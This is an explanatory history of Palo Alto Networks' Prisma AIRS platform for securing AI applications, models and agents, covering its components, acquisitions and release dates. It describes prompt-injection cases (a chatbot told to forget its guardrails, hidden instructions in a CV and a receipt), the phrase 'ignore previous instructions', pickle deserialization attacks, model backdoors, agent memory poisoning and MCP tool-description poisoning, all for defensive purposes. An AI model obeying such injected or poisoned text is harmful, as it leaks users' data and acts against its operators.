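# Palo Alto Networks' 2025 launch of Prisma AIRS, a security platform for AI systems

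## AI Runtime Security, the product that came first (2024 to March 2025)

Prisma AIRS is a commercial platform for protecting the AI applications, models, data and agents that companies build and run. Palo Alto Networks announced it on April 28, 2025, but its oldest part, AI Runtime Security, dates from 2024. That product checks the text going into and coming out of an AI model while an application is running.

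Palo Alto Networks is a publicly traded cybersecurity company in Santa Clara, California. Its core product is the firewall, a device or program that allows or blocks network traffic according to rules. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks delivers strong Q4, sets outlook* put the company's fiscal 2026 revenue at $11.48 billion.

### Why a firewall misses a sentence

A conventional firewall checks features of traffic that a program can assess reliably, such as where a connection comes from, which protocol it uses, whether a file matches known malware, and whether a web address is on a blocklist. An attack on a language model may have none of these features. It can be a polite request in English, typed into a chat window by someone with an ordinary account. Often the firewall cannot even read the request, because prompts travel inside encrypted web traffic. According to Palo Alto Networks'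 *Secure AI Traffic on Managed AIRS for AWS*, a firewall without decryption rules cannot parse a prompt's contents, so its threat inspection does nothing.

The best-known attack of this kind is prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Spencer Thellmann, a product manager at Palo Alto Networks, gave an example in the company's podcast episode *Inside AI Runtime Defense* (2025). A user tells a bank's chatbot to forget its guardrails, pretend he is the bank's manager, and hand over the account data of a customer named John Smith.

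In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the system will read later, so he does not have to talk to the chatbot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it for interview.

David C also explains why this is hard to fix. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" achieves little,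 because an attacker can reword the order in endless ways or write it in another language. Thellmann pointed out that a detector that works only in English fails against German. In the episode, recorded in May 2025, he said that the company's product detected 28 types of injection in eight languages.

Data leakage is a separate risk, in which sensitive information goes into or comes out of a model and reaches someone who has no right to it. Thellmann's example is a shoe shop whose chatbot can answer questions about stock but cannot take orders. A customer types in a credit card number and an address anyway. If the model is later trained on its conversations, it may memorise the number and reveal it to another user. Thellmann spoke of models that fine-tune themselves on what users type, but a deployed model normally changes only when its operator or supplier trains it again, so this kind of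 leak depends on whether they use the conversation logs for training. A leak can also happen without training, when a configuration change gives a chatbot access to customer records and it starts repeating them.

An AI agent can act through tools, for example by sending email or changing files, as well as answer questions, so its mistakes can do direct damage. Thellmann imagined an employee who builds an agent to copy sales leads into Salesforce, a customer database, and gives it permissions that also let it delete records there. Posture management is meant to catch such problems, and can do so before an attack, by finding a company's AI assets and checking their permissions, settings and exposure of data.

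### The announcement of May 7, 2024

Palo Alto Networks (2024) announced three products for these problems on May 7, 2024, under the label Secure AI by Design. The press release also covered AI-based threat detection and in-product assistants.

AI Access Security was for companies whose employees use outside AI tools such as ChatGPT. It was meant to show security staff which tools people were using and let them control access and data. Thellmann later said that between 10 and 30 percent of what employees send to such tools is sensitive. He attributed the figure to company and other data but did not describe the method.

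The other two products dealt with AI that customers run themselves. AI Security Posture Management, an addition to Palo Alto Networks' Prisma Cloud product, looked for vulnerabilities and incorrect settings in models, applications and the resources around them. AI Runtime Security was for running applications, and Palo Alto Networks said it would handle threats including prompt injection, attempts to overload a model and insecure outputs.

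The press release gave only a delivery window, from the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024 through the first quarter of fiscal 2025. The company's fiscal year ends on July 31 (Palo Alto Networks, 2026), so the window ran from May through October 2024.

### Two places to inspect a prompt

AI Runtime Security eventually offered two ways to access the text. The first, the network intercept, is a firewall that the customer places between an application and a model.

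To install the product, the customer first connects its cloud account to Strata Cloud Manager, Palo Alto Networks' management console. The software then discovers the customer's applications, identifies unprotected traffic, and supplies Terraform templates (scripts that create cloud infrastructure) for deploying a firewall, according to the company's *What's New in the NetSec Platform*.

From then on, the application's requests to the model pass through the firewall. The firewall decrypts each one and, if the destination is a known model, forwards the contents to a Palo Alto Networks cloud service for inspection. The customer's AI security profile, a set of rules covering prompt injection, web addresses and sensitive data, determines whether the firewall blocks a threat or only raises an alert. The customer also sets a time limit for the inspection, between 1 and 300 seconds according to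 Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Profiles*, and chooses whether the firewall should let the traffic through when the limit runs out, let it through and report any threat afterwards, or block it.

This arrangement appeals to security teams because they can install it without asking developers to rewrite anything. However, the application has to trust the firewall's certificate, or decryption fails, and the traffic has to be routed correctly. Mariusz Gebala, an engineer who works with the company's products, built the network intercept in Microsoft's Azure cloud and published independent notes on it. He ran into eight problems that are hard to find in the documentation or missing from it. In most cases, the setup looked complete but the firewall scanned nothing. One engineer's lab work is weak evidence about customers in general, but a safeguard that can fail without any sign needs testing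 after installation, for instance with a harmless injection that it should block.

The second way is the API intercept. An API is an interface through which one program calls another. Here the application's own code sends each prompt or response to a scanning service and gets back a verdict, so the intercept doesn't need a place in the network. A sample in Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases* has nearly the same bank-manager prompt that Thellmann used. The service returns the action "block", the category "malicious" and a field that identifies the prompt as an injection. In another sample, which checks a response, a user asks to move a customer to Mars, the model writes a database command that would change the customer's city, and the service flags the command.

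The application sends the text directly, so there is nothing to decrypt, and the method works with any model, public or private. Palo Alto Networks' developer documentation, *AI Runtime Security*, listed a limit of 2 megabytes for an immediate scan and 5 megabytes for a scan with a delayed result. The larger limitation is that the verdict is only a recommendation, so developers have to write the code that acts on it. If they forget to add the scan call somewhere, the text there goes unchecked.

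### One chatbot, both routes

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders and read documents that customers upload. Someone uploads a receipt and asks for a refund. The receipt contains an extra line, in white text on a white background, telling the chatbot to fetch the last ten orders and include the buyers' addresses in its answer. The application extracts all the text, including the hidden line, and sends it to the model in the same prompt as the shop's own instructions. Without protection, the model may well follow the hidden instruction.

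The shop could put the network intercept in front of the model and use the settings from Palo Alto Networks' *Use Case*, the company's sample configuration for a medical chatbot, replacing health records with customer addresses. The firewall would then block prompt injections, raise an alert when personal data appeared in the model's responses, and wait up to five seconds for each inspection. If the cloud service detected the hidden line in time, the firewall would drop the request before it reached the model.

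If the inspection takes longer than five seconds, the prompt goes through and the security team finds out from the log. The firewall also checks the model's answer, and the addresses in it match a data pattern. But under the borrowed settings a match only produces an alert, so the attacker still gets the answer. To stop this, the shop would have to change the rule from alert to block, which would sometimes block legitimate replies that contain an address.

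Even a successful block caused trouble for the application. *AI Runtime Firewall*, Palo Alto Networks' release notes for the network product, acknowledged in March 2026 that the firewall stopped a threat by dropping the packet and resetting the connection. A chatbot could not tell this from a network fault, so it would resend the same prompt, lose the connection again, and keep the customer waiting with no explanation.

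To address this, the company added a custom error response. The firewall can now return an HTTP error code that signals the application to stop retrying, along with details of the threat and an identifier for finding the log entry. The feature works for customers who manage their firewalls with Panorama, another of the company's consoles, but they have to switch it on. Otherwise the firewall still drops and resets connections.

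On the API route, the chatbot's code sends the prompt to the scanning service before it calls the model. It could also send the receipt's text separately, which would show that the problem lies in the upload rather than the customer's question. Because the code receives the verdict, it can respond to a "block" by telling the customer that it cannot process the file, or by passing the case to a member of staff. Palo Alto Networks' *Empower Developers to Secure AI Applications Through Code* (2024) listed custom error responses among the API's features at its launch in November 2024, sixteen months before the firewall had them. If the prompt passes, the code calls the model and scans the answer before showing it. This route requires extra code and adds two network calls to every exchange.

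Neither route helps if the detector fails to recognise the hidden line as an instruction, and there is little evidence of how often that would happen. Palo Alto Networks' November 2025 datasheet, *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime Security*, gives percentages for malware detection and for web attacks but none for prompt injection. David C advises readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and would put more of the effort into limiting what a model can do after an injection succeeds. He quotes a rule that a model should have only a party's privileges while it is processing that party's text. If the chatbot could open only the uploader's own orders, a hidden instruction in the receipt could not make it reveal a stranger's address.

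### The rollout, cloud by cloud

Palo Alto Networks' publications give different dates for when customers could first use AI Runtime Security. On July 31, Patel (2024) wrote in *Secure AI Applications by Design. AI Runtime Security, Now Available* that customers could use it on Google Cloud from that day, and that support for Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) was some weeks away. The company's general list of new features also has the product under July, but its release notes, *What's New in September 2024* (Palo Alto Networks, 2024), include the entry "AI Runtime Security in GCP" (Google Cloud). Perhaps sales opened on July 31, the last day of the fiscal year, and a fuller software release followed. The company has not explained the difference, so the launch can be dated only to summer 2024.

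Support for AWS and Azure came later than the company had promised in August, though still within the window it gave in May. In a release of August 13, reproduced in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Rolls out Secure AI by Design Portfolio*, the company promised both for later that month. It also listed AI Security Posture Management as available that week and AI Access Security as due on August 15. The entries for AWS and Azure first appear in Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in October 2024* (2024). On October 11 the company reissued Patel's article as Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Applications by Design. AI Runtime Security, Now Available* (2024), which lists all three clouds as available.

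The API followed on November 19, 2024, with a free 90-day trial for customers who had credits for the company's software firewalls. Palo Alto Networks called the combination of network and API enforcement a market first but did not compare it with any competitor's product.

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security*, the release notes for the API intercept, lists the additions of early 2025. In January the company added a central page for managing applications, keys and security profiles, and in February it added management of the firewalls through Panorama. In March it added two detectors. One looks for hateful, sexual, violent or profane content in prompts and responses, and can block a request or rewrite the output. The other looks for malicious code in a model's output and covers seven languages, including Python, JavaScript and PowerShell. A developer who pastes a model's code straight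 into a program risks running malicious code even if nobody has attacked the prompt.

The company retroactively applied the Prisma AIRS name, which did not exist in 2024, to older entries in those release notes. The October 2024 entry now has the heading "Extend Prisma AIRS AI Network Security Across AWS and Azure", where the original notes had "AI Runtime Security in AWS" and a matching line for Azure. The company later renamed the two intercepts as well, to AI Runtime Firewall and AI Runtime API. Entries dated before April 2025 therefore describe AI Runtime Security, even if their headings use a different name.

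## The April 2025 announcement and its five components

Palo Alto Networks introduced the Prisma AIRS name on April 28, 2025, as the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry meeting, opened in San Francisco. Its press release (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) listed five components: model scanning, posture management, AI red teaming, runtime security and AI agent security.

On the same day, the company updated Cortex, its platform for security operations teams, and announced that it would buy Protect AI, a Seattle startup with similar products, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025). Palo Alto Networks demonstrated Prisma AIRS on April 29 at a livestreamed event, and Investing.com published the transcript as *Palo Alto Networks at Hello Tomorrow* (2025).

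### The case for a single platform

Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, argued in the press release that the last thing customers needed was more "point products", or single-purpose tools. Anand Oswal, who ran its network security business, said at the event that customers could already choose among several products in each of the five areas, but that each product had its own management console and the products did not share information about threats.

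Using one platform for both testing and filtering can save work. Suppose a company tests its chatbot with one supplier's tool and finds that the chatbot reveals order histories when somebody asks in Portuguese. If another supplier makes the chatbot's filter, an employee has to work out a new rule and enter it. In Oswal's demonstration, Prisma AIRS generated the rules from the test results.

The press release gives no figures showing that customers with one platform suffer fewer attacks or spend less. Before the launch, ABI Research assessed the company's general strategy in *Palo Alto Networks Announces New AI Offerings and Platform-Based Solutions* (2025). It saw savings in products that already work together but warned of lock-in, where a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that switching becomes difficult. Its example was encryption, which companies may have to replace once quantum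 computers can break current methods. Lock-in could also affect AI security, because a customer who switches to a better prompt filter from another supplier may lose the old filter's links to the rest of the platform.

ABI Research also noted that many suppliers build their platforms partly by buying other companies, so some parts may fit together badly. It advised customers to test a platform before committing. This advice applied to Prisma AIRS because Palo Alto Networks planned to add Protect AI's products to it. Futurum Group's *Is Platformization in Cybersecurity Inevitable as AI Drives Vendor Consolidation?* reports a survey of 1,008 decision makers from the second half of 2025, in which 43 percent of organizations planned to add security vendors rather than reduce their number.

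### Model scanning

Few companies train a large model from scratch, and developers usually download one from a public library and adapt it. Palo Alto Networks said model scanning would check models for vulnerabilities, and it listed tampering, malicious scripts and deserialization attacks as the dangers.

A deserialization attack hides code in a file so that the code runs when a program loads the file. A model in use exists as objects in the computer's memory. To save the model, a program converts those objects into a string of bytes (serialization), and to load it, a program rebuilds the objects from the bytes (deserialization).

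The danger depends on the file format. Python, the programming language most AI developers use, has a format called pickle, which stores a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. An instruction can make Python import a function and call it with particular arguments. Python needs this ability because it can rebuild some objects only by calling a function. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and by default Python allows harmful ones. An attacker can take a working model, add an instruction that runs an operating-system command, and upload the result under a plausible name.

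A data scientist at a bank might download such a model to sort customer complaints by topic. When she loads it, the hidden instruction sends the cloud passwords on her computer to the attacker. The model then finishes loading and sorts the complaints correctly. A prompt filter has nothing to inspect because she has not typed a prompt.

A scanner can catch this by reading the file's instructions without running them and looking for calls that a model file doesn't need, such as one that starts another program. Developers can also choose a format that stores only numbers and descriptions of them, so the file can't contain a function call.

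Tampering can be harder to detect. An attacker could alter a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that it approves any loan application containing a certain phrase, without putting malicious code in the file. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's can show whether it was changed after publication, but doesn't help if the publisher built in the response to the phrase. A tester would then have to examine the model's behavior and happen to try that phrase. Palo Alto Networks (2025) made a similar distinction that November, with one component for the integrity of the model itself and red teaming for its behavior.

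At the event, Oswal scanned two models that were not yet in production. The platform found a deserialization vulnerability in one and recommended blocking it, and he blocked it with a click. He said that the company's malware engine analyzed 80 to 100 million files a day and that "we're extending that" to models. The volume shows long experience with malware but is not evidence of accuracy on model files, and his wording suggests that the extension to models was still under way.

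### Posture management

In the press release, Palo Alto Networks promised that posture management would reveal risks such as excessive permissions and exposed data. Oswal demonstrated it on a sales-leads agent that could delete Salesforce records. The agent was built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for making agents with little or no programming. The platform flagged the permissions and suggested a correction, which Oswal accepted. Thellmann described nearly the same case on the company's podcast a month later.

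To find such problems, the software connects to the customer's cloud and business accounts, lists the agents, models and datasets there, and reads the permissions of each. A program can do this reliably, but deciding whether a permission is excessive is harder because that depends on the agent's job. For example, an agent that merges duplicate customer records has to delete some of them. If the software lacks this information, it raises a false alarm, and a customer who accepts the one-click correction breaks the agent.

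A team might expose data by copying support tickets into a cloud folder to train a model and leaving the folder open to every employee. The software can check the folder's access settings and search a sample of the tickets for card numbers, but only in accounts the customer has connected. It would miss a copy in an employee's personal account.

The company had already announced AI Security Posture Management in 2024 as part of Prisma Cloud. The press release for Prisma AIRS does not explain how the new component related to the earlier one.

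### AI red teaming

For red teaming, Palo Alto Networks promised automated attacks by an agent that would learn and adapt as a real attacker does. Adaptation matters because a chatbot that refuses a request may grant it in another form. For example, an insurer's chatbot might refuse to show a stranger Maria Lopez's claim. The stranger could then ask it to draft a sample letter about a claim, and next to make the letter more realistic with details from the Lopez file. An adaptive tester would use the first refusal to write its next attempt, instead of recording it and moving to the next prompt on a fixed list.

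In a typical test of this kind, one model writes an attack, the application answers, and a second model or a set of rules judges whether the attack succeeded. The attacking model then revises its prompt and tries again. The tester needs the working application because the weakness may come from how the operator connected the model to the claims database. Oswal said the company's version used several agents but did not describe how they divided the work.

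In the demonstration, the platform listed ten applications and two agents that nobody had tested. Oswal said a test run could take hours and showed a shortened one. The results included advice on which form of protection to install and which rules to use. The platform could set up protection for cloud applications in the cloud where they ran, and could use the API for agents from low-code platforms.

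An application that passes red teaming has withstood only the attacks in the test. When one company supplies both the red teaming and the filter, both may miss an attack that its researchers do not know about. The company also has a commercial interest in finding problems that its own filter can fix. A customer can reduce both risks by having an outside team test the application as well.

### Runtime security

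This component did the same job as the existing AI Runtime Security. Palo Alto Networks said it would protect applications against prompt injection, malicious code, toxic content, data leaks, resource overload and hallucination. Oswal said it had over a thousand ready-made patterns for recognizing sensitive data.

In a resource overload attack, an attacker might send a shop's chatbot thousands of requests for the longest possible answers, so real customers wait and the shop pays for the computing time. Limiting the length of answers and the number of requests per user can stop much of this without analyzing what the prompts mean.

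A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement from a model, and it can occur without an attack. Suppose an airline gives its chatbot a policy that allows refunds for 30 days, and the chatbot tells a passenger that she has 90. A second program can compare the answer with the policy and flag the contradiction. Palo Alto Networks calls its version of this check contextual grounding, and the company's *What's New in 2025* (2025) dates it to May, the month after the announcement. If the airline forgot to update the policy document, an answer that repeats the old rule will pass, because the check relies on the text it is given.

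### AI agent security

The company presented AI agents as the newest source of risk, but its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told the audience that agents were still at an early stage. He said the industry had much more to do on permissions and on how agents communicate with each other. He also repeated a joke from the conference that the S in MCP stands for security. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting models to tools and data.

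Palo Alto Networks named identity impersonation, memory manipulation and tool misuse as threats to AI agents, but its press release does not define these terms.

In impersonation, an attacker poses as a person or program that the agent trusts, or acts under the agent's own identity. Suppose the purchasing agent takes instructions from a finance agent, and an attacker posing as the finance agent sends it a message asking it to pay an invoice today. If the purchasing agent judges the sender by the text alone, it may pay. Ordinary software outside the language model can check senders reliably by requiring a cryptographic credential from each one. If the attacker has stolen a valid credential, monitoring may still detect unusual activity, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account.

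Memory manipulation exploits the notes that many agents keep between tasks. Here the attacker emails the purchasing agent to say that a regular supplier has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number. Two weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, an employee approves it, and the agent pays the attacker. The request looks normal on the day of the payment, so the best time to check is when the agent saves the note. A filter that searches for hidden commands could easily miss the note, because it contains only a false fact. A safer system would record where each note came from and refuse to change payment details based on an email alone.

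SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks buys Protect AI for reported $500M+* (2025) illustrates tool misuse with a programming agent that can change a company's code on GitHub. Attackers might get the agent to insert malicious code. Security software can compare each action with the user's request before the agent carries it out. An agent asked to correct spelling in the manual, for example, has no reason to edit the login page. The software can also require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo.

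Oswal divided agent security into what an agent has permission to do, which overlaps with posture management, and how it behaves while working, which overlaps with runtime security. In his demonstration, he treated the Salesforce agent's permissions as a posture problem. As the company presented it in April, agent security largely extended the other components to a new kind of software.

### An older product under a new name

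Palo Alto Networks said in the press release that Prisma AIRS built on Secure AI by Design, the 2024 group of products that included AI Runtime Security. The letters AIRS match the initials of that older product. Kong, which makes software for managing API traffic, spells out the name in its listing for a plugin that Palo Alto Networks maintains, *Prisma AI Runtime Security (AIRS) API Intercept*.

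In May 2025, the product page, Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing Prisma AIRS*, described all five components, but its web address still contained "prisma-ai-runtime-security" too. The PDF of the launch release (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) links to the same address. At the April event, customers in a promotional video talked about AI Runtime Security, and so did Oswal when he showed traffic passing through the new platform.

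Palo Alto Networks did not mention a name change in the press release or launch blog, and the release's trademark notice lists both names, so the evidence for a renaming is indirect. A November 2025 company datasheet calls AI Runtime Security a component of Prisma AIRS, which suggests that the company extended the product's name to a larger group that includes it. The runtime component had been on sale since 2024, so most of what was new in April was in the other four components.

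### The purchase of Protect AI

Palo Alto Networks (2025) had signed a definitive agreement to buy Protect AI but still needed regulatory approval. It expected to complete the purchase by the first quarter of its fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025.

Palo Alto Networks did not disclose the price of the Protect AI acquisition, but unnamed sources told GeekWire that it was above $500 million. Kovacs, in *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI*, cited an earlier estimate of $650 million to $700 million from sources of the Israeli newspaper Globes. Investors had reportedly valued Protect AI at $400 million in 2024, so even the lower figure was at least 25% above that valuation.

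GeekWire reported that Protect AI was three years old and had about 120 employees in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Former engineering leaders from Amazon and Oracle had founded it, and it had bought four smaller ventures: Laiyer AI, SydeLabs, Rebuff and Huntr. Palo Alto Networks would have to integrate a company that had grown partly through acquisitions.

Protect AI's Recon tested AI applications before release with a library of 450 simulated attacks, and its Layer product filtered malicious prompts once an application was in use. The two products were similar to the red teaming and runtime components of Prisma AIRS. SiliconANGLE remarked that the new platform covered many of the same uses as Protect AI's products.

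Palo Alto Networks said that buying Protect AI would help it carry out its plans for Prisma AIRS faster and more completely. It may have needed Protect AI's technology to finish some components, or it may mainly have wanted the staff and customers. The two press releases of April 28 give some support to the first explanation. The company used the present tense to describe what Prisma AIRS does in the launch release, but wrote in the Protect AI release that the platform "will enable" customers to meet their needs for model scanning, posture management and agent security.

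### No release dates

The launch release gives no date for any of the five components. SiliconANGLE reported that new versions of the company's Prisma Access Browser and Cortex XSIAM security software, announced the same day, would be available by July 31.

Palo Alto Networks' launch blog post, *Deploy Bravely with Prisma AIRS* (2025), told readers they could now discover, assess and protect all their AI applications, models, datasets and agents. A notice at the end warned that any unreleased features mentioned in the post might arrive late or never, and advised customers to base purchases on what was generally available. The notice does not identify which features were unreleased. It appears to be standard legal wording, since the Protect AI release carries the same notice.

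Palo Alto Networks' release notes for April 2025, *New Features* (2025), list only two additions: support for private clouds and new ways to upgrade the firewall. They don't mention model scanning or red teaming, so a customer who wanted either would have had to ask the company whether it was ready.

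## What was delivered after the launch (April 2025 to late 2026)

Customers who bought Prisma AIRS in spring 2025 got runtime security and, from May, some protection for AI agents. Model scanning and red teaming followed in October, six months after the announcement. Palo Alto Networks released posture management in stages, the broadest in August 2026.

| Component announced in April 2025 | First dated release | What that release covered |
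|---|---|---|
| Runtime security | Summer 2024, as AI Runtime Security | Prompts and responses of running applications |
| AI agent security | May 2025 | Agents built on low-code platforms |
| Model scanning | October 2025, as AI Model Security | Models from public libraries and the customer's own storage |
| AI red teaming | October 2025 | Simulated attacks on models, applications and agents |
| Posture management | October 2025 by the company's account, November 2025 in its release notes | Agents on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds |

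### Which dates to trust

Palo Alto Networks publishes release notes for Prisma AIRS both by month and by product, and the two sets don't match. The monthly notes for July 2025 list the scanning API, management through Panorama and support for Google Cloud as new, although customers had been using all three for months. The API, for example, appears under its original name in Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in November 2024* (2024). The monthly pages for 2025 show update dates of May 2026, so the company may have compiled them long afterward. A feature listed there existed by the month given but could be older.

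The dates for spring and summer 2025 are better supported. The product notes also date the API features to May, and Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in 2025 (Network Intercept)* (2025) confirms the April date for the firewall features.

Model scanning and red teaming both date from October 2025. In a press release of October 28, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced Prisma AIRS 2.0 as "available today", with AI Agent Security, AI Red Teaming and AI Model Security as its three modules. The company called the modules "enhanced", which might mean that earlier versions existed. However, SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks introduces Prisma AIRS 2.0, Cortex Cloud 2.0 and AgentiX* (2025) describes them as new, and Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Enterprise* (2026) credits version 2.0 with adding model security, red teaming and posture management.

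The monthly notes for May, July and August 2025 mention no preview of model scanning or red teaming. Palo Alto Networks' *Features Introduced*, a contents page updated on September 19, lists only the network and API intercepts. This is weak evidence that the other modules were unavailable, since the page belongs to the runtime product's notes and might have omitted them. Some customers may have had early access, but October is the best estimate for the general release.

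### Protect AI joins the platform

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on July 22, 2025, about three months before the deadline it had set. In the announcement, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said that Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, would become vice president of product for Prisma AIRS. The companies had not yet combined their products, and two weeks later they had separate booths at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

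Fourteen weeks after closing its purchase of Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks said that version 2.0 completed the integration. According to the company's *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the new model scanner drew on Huntr, a community of 18,000 security researchers and one of the ventures Protect AI had bought. The scanner also used WildFire, Palo Alto Networks' own malware analysis service.

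This sequence supports the idea that the company needed Protect AI's technology to finish some of the components it announced in April. It doesn't show how much of those components existed when Oswal gave his demonstration.

### AI Model Security

With AI Model Security, customers create groups of rules for different model sources. They can set stricter rules for models from Hugging Face, a public library, than for models in their own storage. Palo Alto Networks says a scan checks one version of a model against the rules and returns a pass or fail, with evidence for every finding.

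The bank whose data scientist downloads a model to sort complaints could require every model from Hugging Face to use safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers but no executable code. The scan would then reject a pickle file even if it contained nothing malicious. Since March 2026, Palo Alto Networks has supplied instructions and sample code for converting a rejected model to an approved format. But converting a pickle file usually means loading it, which can run code in the file, so the data scientist should do this on an isolated machine unless she trusts it.

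Palo Alto Networks said version 2.0 could detect architectural backdoors and data poisoning. Finding a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that gets any loan approved, is harder than checking a file's format. An architectural backdoor is an extra path in the model's structure that changes the answer when a trigger appears, so a scanner can look for suspicious connections between layers. Data poisoning corrupts training examples and can leave the structure unchanged, affecting only the weights, which are hard to interpret.

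In October 2025, the company said its scanner covered more than 25 threat patterns and 20 file formats. It did not publish the share of backdoored models the scanner catches or the share of sound models it rejects. A pass means that the scan found no violation of the customer's rules, which does not prove that the model is safe.

In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks added scanning for models stored in JFrog Artifactory and GitLab, which software teams use to keep code and other files. It also let customers label scans, for example as "production". Since July, customers have been able to write their own rules that combine labels and scan results, so the bank could block a production model with an unsuitable license but allow the same model in an experiment.

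### AI Red Teaming

AI Red Teaming sends simulated attacks to a model, application or agent and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. The customer can choose from three kinds of scan:

- An attack library scan uses a ready-made collection covering security, harmful content and compliance with published standards.
- An agent scan uses a language model to write attacks and adapt them to the target's replies. It can run with no inside knowledge of the target, partial knowledge or full details.
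- A custom scan runs prompts that the customer uploads, for example an insurer's own tests for leaks of claims data.

Palo Alto Networks advertised a library of more than 500 attacks in version 2.0. Protect AI's Recon had 450 in April, so the new library may be an expansion of Recon's, although Palo Alto Networks did not say so.

A language model judges whether each attack succeeded, and the risk score depends on its verdicts. If it wrongly counts an attack as successful, the score is too high, and if it misses a success, a real weakness stays hidden. In August 2026, Palo Alto Networks acknowledged that the model could make mistakes. Until then, customers had to accept the result or keep their own corrections elsewhere.

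Reviewers can now read the judge's reasoning, change a verdict and recalculate the score. This can make the report more accurate, but it also gives a team with a release deadline a way to improve its own score. The software records who made each change and marks the changed verdicts in the downloaded report, so an auditor can check them.

The ready-made tests initially had gaps. A chatbot that revealed order histories only in Portuguese could have passed them until April 2026, when Palo Alto Networks added tests in Portuguese, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Simplified Chinese. The tests also missed attacks such as the instruction hidden in a receipt uploaded to the shop. In July, Palo Alto Networks began testing applications with PDF and Markdown files, and acknowledged that a text-only scan could not detect such attacks.

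The July release also tests whether an attacker can get an agent to combine harmless tools in a harmful way. One tool might legitimately retrieve a password and another send email, but an agent that uses them in sequence could email the password to a stranger. The scan lists the agent's tools, works out which combinations could cause harm, and checks that data can pass from one tool to the next before attempting the attack.

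A test for memory manipulation followed in August. The scanner first checks whether the agent can save information and retrieve it in a later session, then tries to plant false information through ordinary conversation. If the attempt succeeds, the customer has to delete the false information by hand, so testing a copy of the purchasing agent would be safer than testing the one the company uses to pay its bills.

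In April 2025, Oswal demonstrated test results being turned into protective rules. A similar feature first appeared in the release notes in January 2026. It recommends settings for the runtime filter, but the customer has to create the security profile and apply it manually.

### Protection for agents and their tools

Agent security reached customers sooner because part of it extended the existing API. In May 2025, Palo Alto Networks added protection for agents built on Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and VoiceFlow. The company promised to guard these agents against unauthorized actions and manipulation but did not explain how the protection worked.

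The same release let customers define topics that a chatbot should accept or refuse, so an airline could keep its chatbot from giving medical advice. It also let the API replace each character of sensitive data, such as a bank account number, with an X in its scan results. This makes the data less likely to leak from security logs.

The next addition was a set of security checks for MCP, the common standard for connecting models to tools. An agent using MCP relies on a written description of each tool to decide when and how to use it. An attacker who controls the description can add instructions, such as telling the agent to send private files with every request. Palo Alto Networks calls this context poisoning. Prisma AIRS checks the tool's description, the agent's request and the tool's reply, and looks for passwords and access keys in them. These checks are listed under October 2025 in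 the monthly notes but under September in the product notes.

In September the company also released its own MCP server, which agents can use as a scanning tool. Customers set it up by adding the server's address and an access key to a configuration file. This is useful on low-code platforms, where customers may have no convenient place to insert a scanning call between the agent and its other tools.

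### Posture management in pieces

Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* is about the older Prisma Cloud product, so it does not show when Prisma AIRS customers could use posture management in the new platform.

The press release for version 2.0 did not list posture management as a module. In a blog post the same day, the company said the platform could find every agent, map its permissions and detect shared credentials. According to the release notes, Palo Alto Networks introduced AI Agent Discovery in November 2025, which covered only agents built with certain Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. It recorded each agent's model, knowledge sources and tools. It could also track what agents did, though mainly on Amazon's cloud.

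Another product, SaaS Agent Security, covered agents inside business software. To use it, customers need one of three licenses for the company's business-software security products, according to Palo Alto Networks' *SaaS Agent Security Overview*. In January 2026, SaaS Agent Security began showing the tools connected to each agent, such as a function for updating a database. A security team needs this kind of information to find an agent like the one in Oswal's demonstration.

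In August 2026 the company connected Prisma AIRS to the posture management in Cortex Cloud, its cloud security platform. Customers could see their models, datasets and agents on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, along with the risks and the connections between them. The company said some customers had previously needed to switch between the two products for a complete picture. The integration worked only if the customer's Strata Cloud Manager account was in the Americas region.

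Posture management for agents can reasonably be dated to October 2025, if the company's account is accurate. Models and datasets did not appear in the same view until ten months later.

### Version 3.0

On March 23, 2026, Palo Alto Networks announced Prisma AIRS 3.0, which focused on AI agents. According to the company's *Delivering end-to-end discovery, risk assessment and protection across the agentic lifecycle* (2026), the new version could find agents on employees' computers as well as in cloud and business software. This extended posture management to coding assistants that developers might install without telling the security team.

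The company also announced Agent Artifact Security, which maps an agent's structure and scans it for vulnerabilities, much as model scanning does for models. The release notes for March and April 2026 have no entry for it, but they list smaller improvements, including easier red teaming of Copilot Studio agents.

Much of the runtime protection added in version 3.0 was not yet generally available in March. The AI Agent Gateway was in limited preview, and Agentic Endpoint Security, for AI software on employees' devices, depended on Palo Alto Networks completing its purchase of another company, Koi.

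### The AI Gateway

The gateway became generally available on July 16, 2026. It uses technology from Portkey, which Palo Alto Networks had finished buying on May 29 (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). It sits between a customer's AI applications and the models, tools and other agents they communicate with, so the customer can apply one set of rules to all that traffic.

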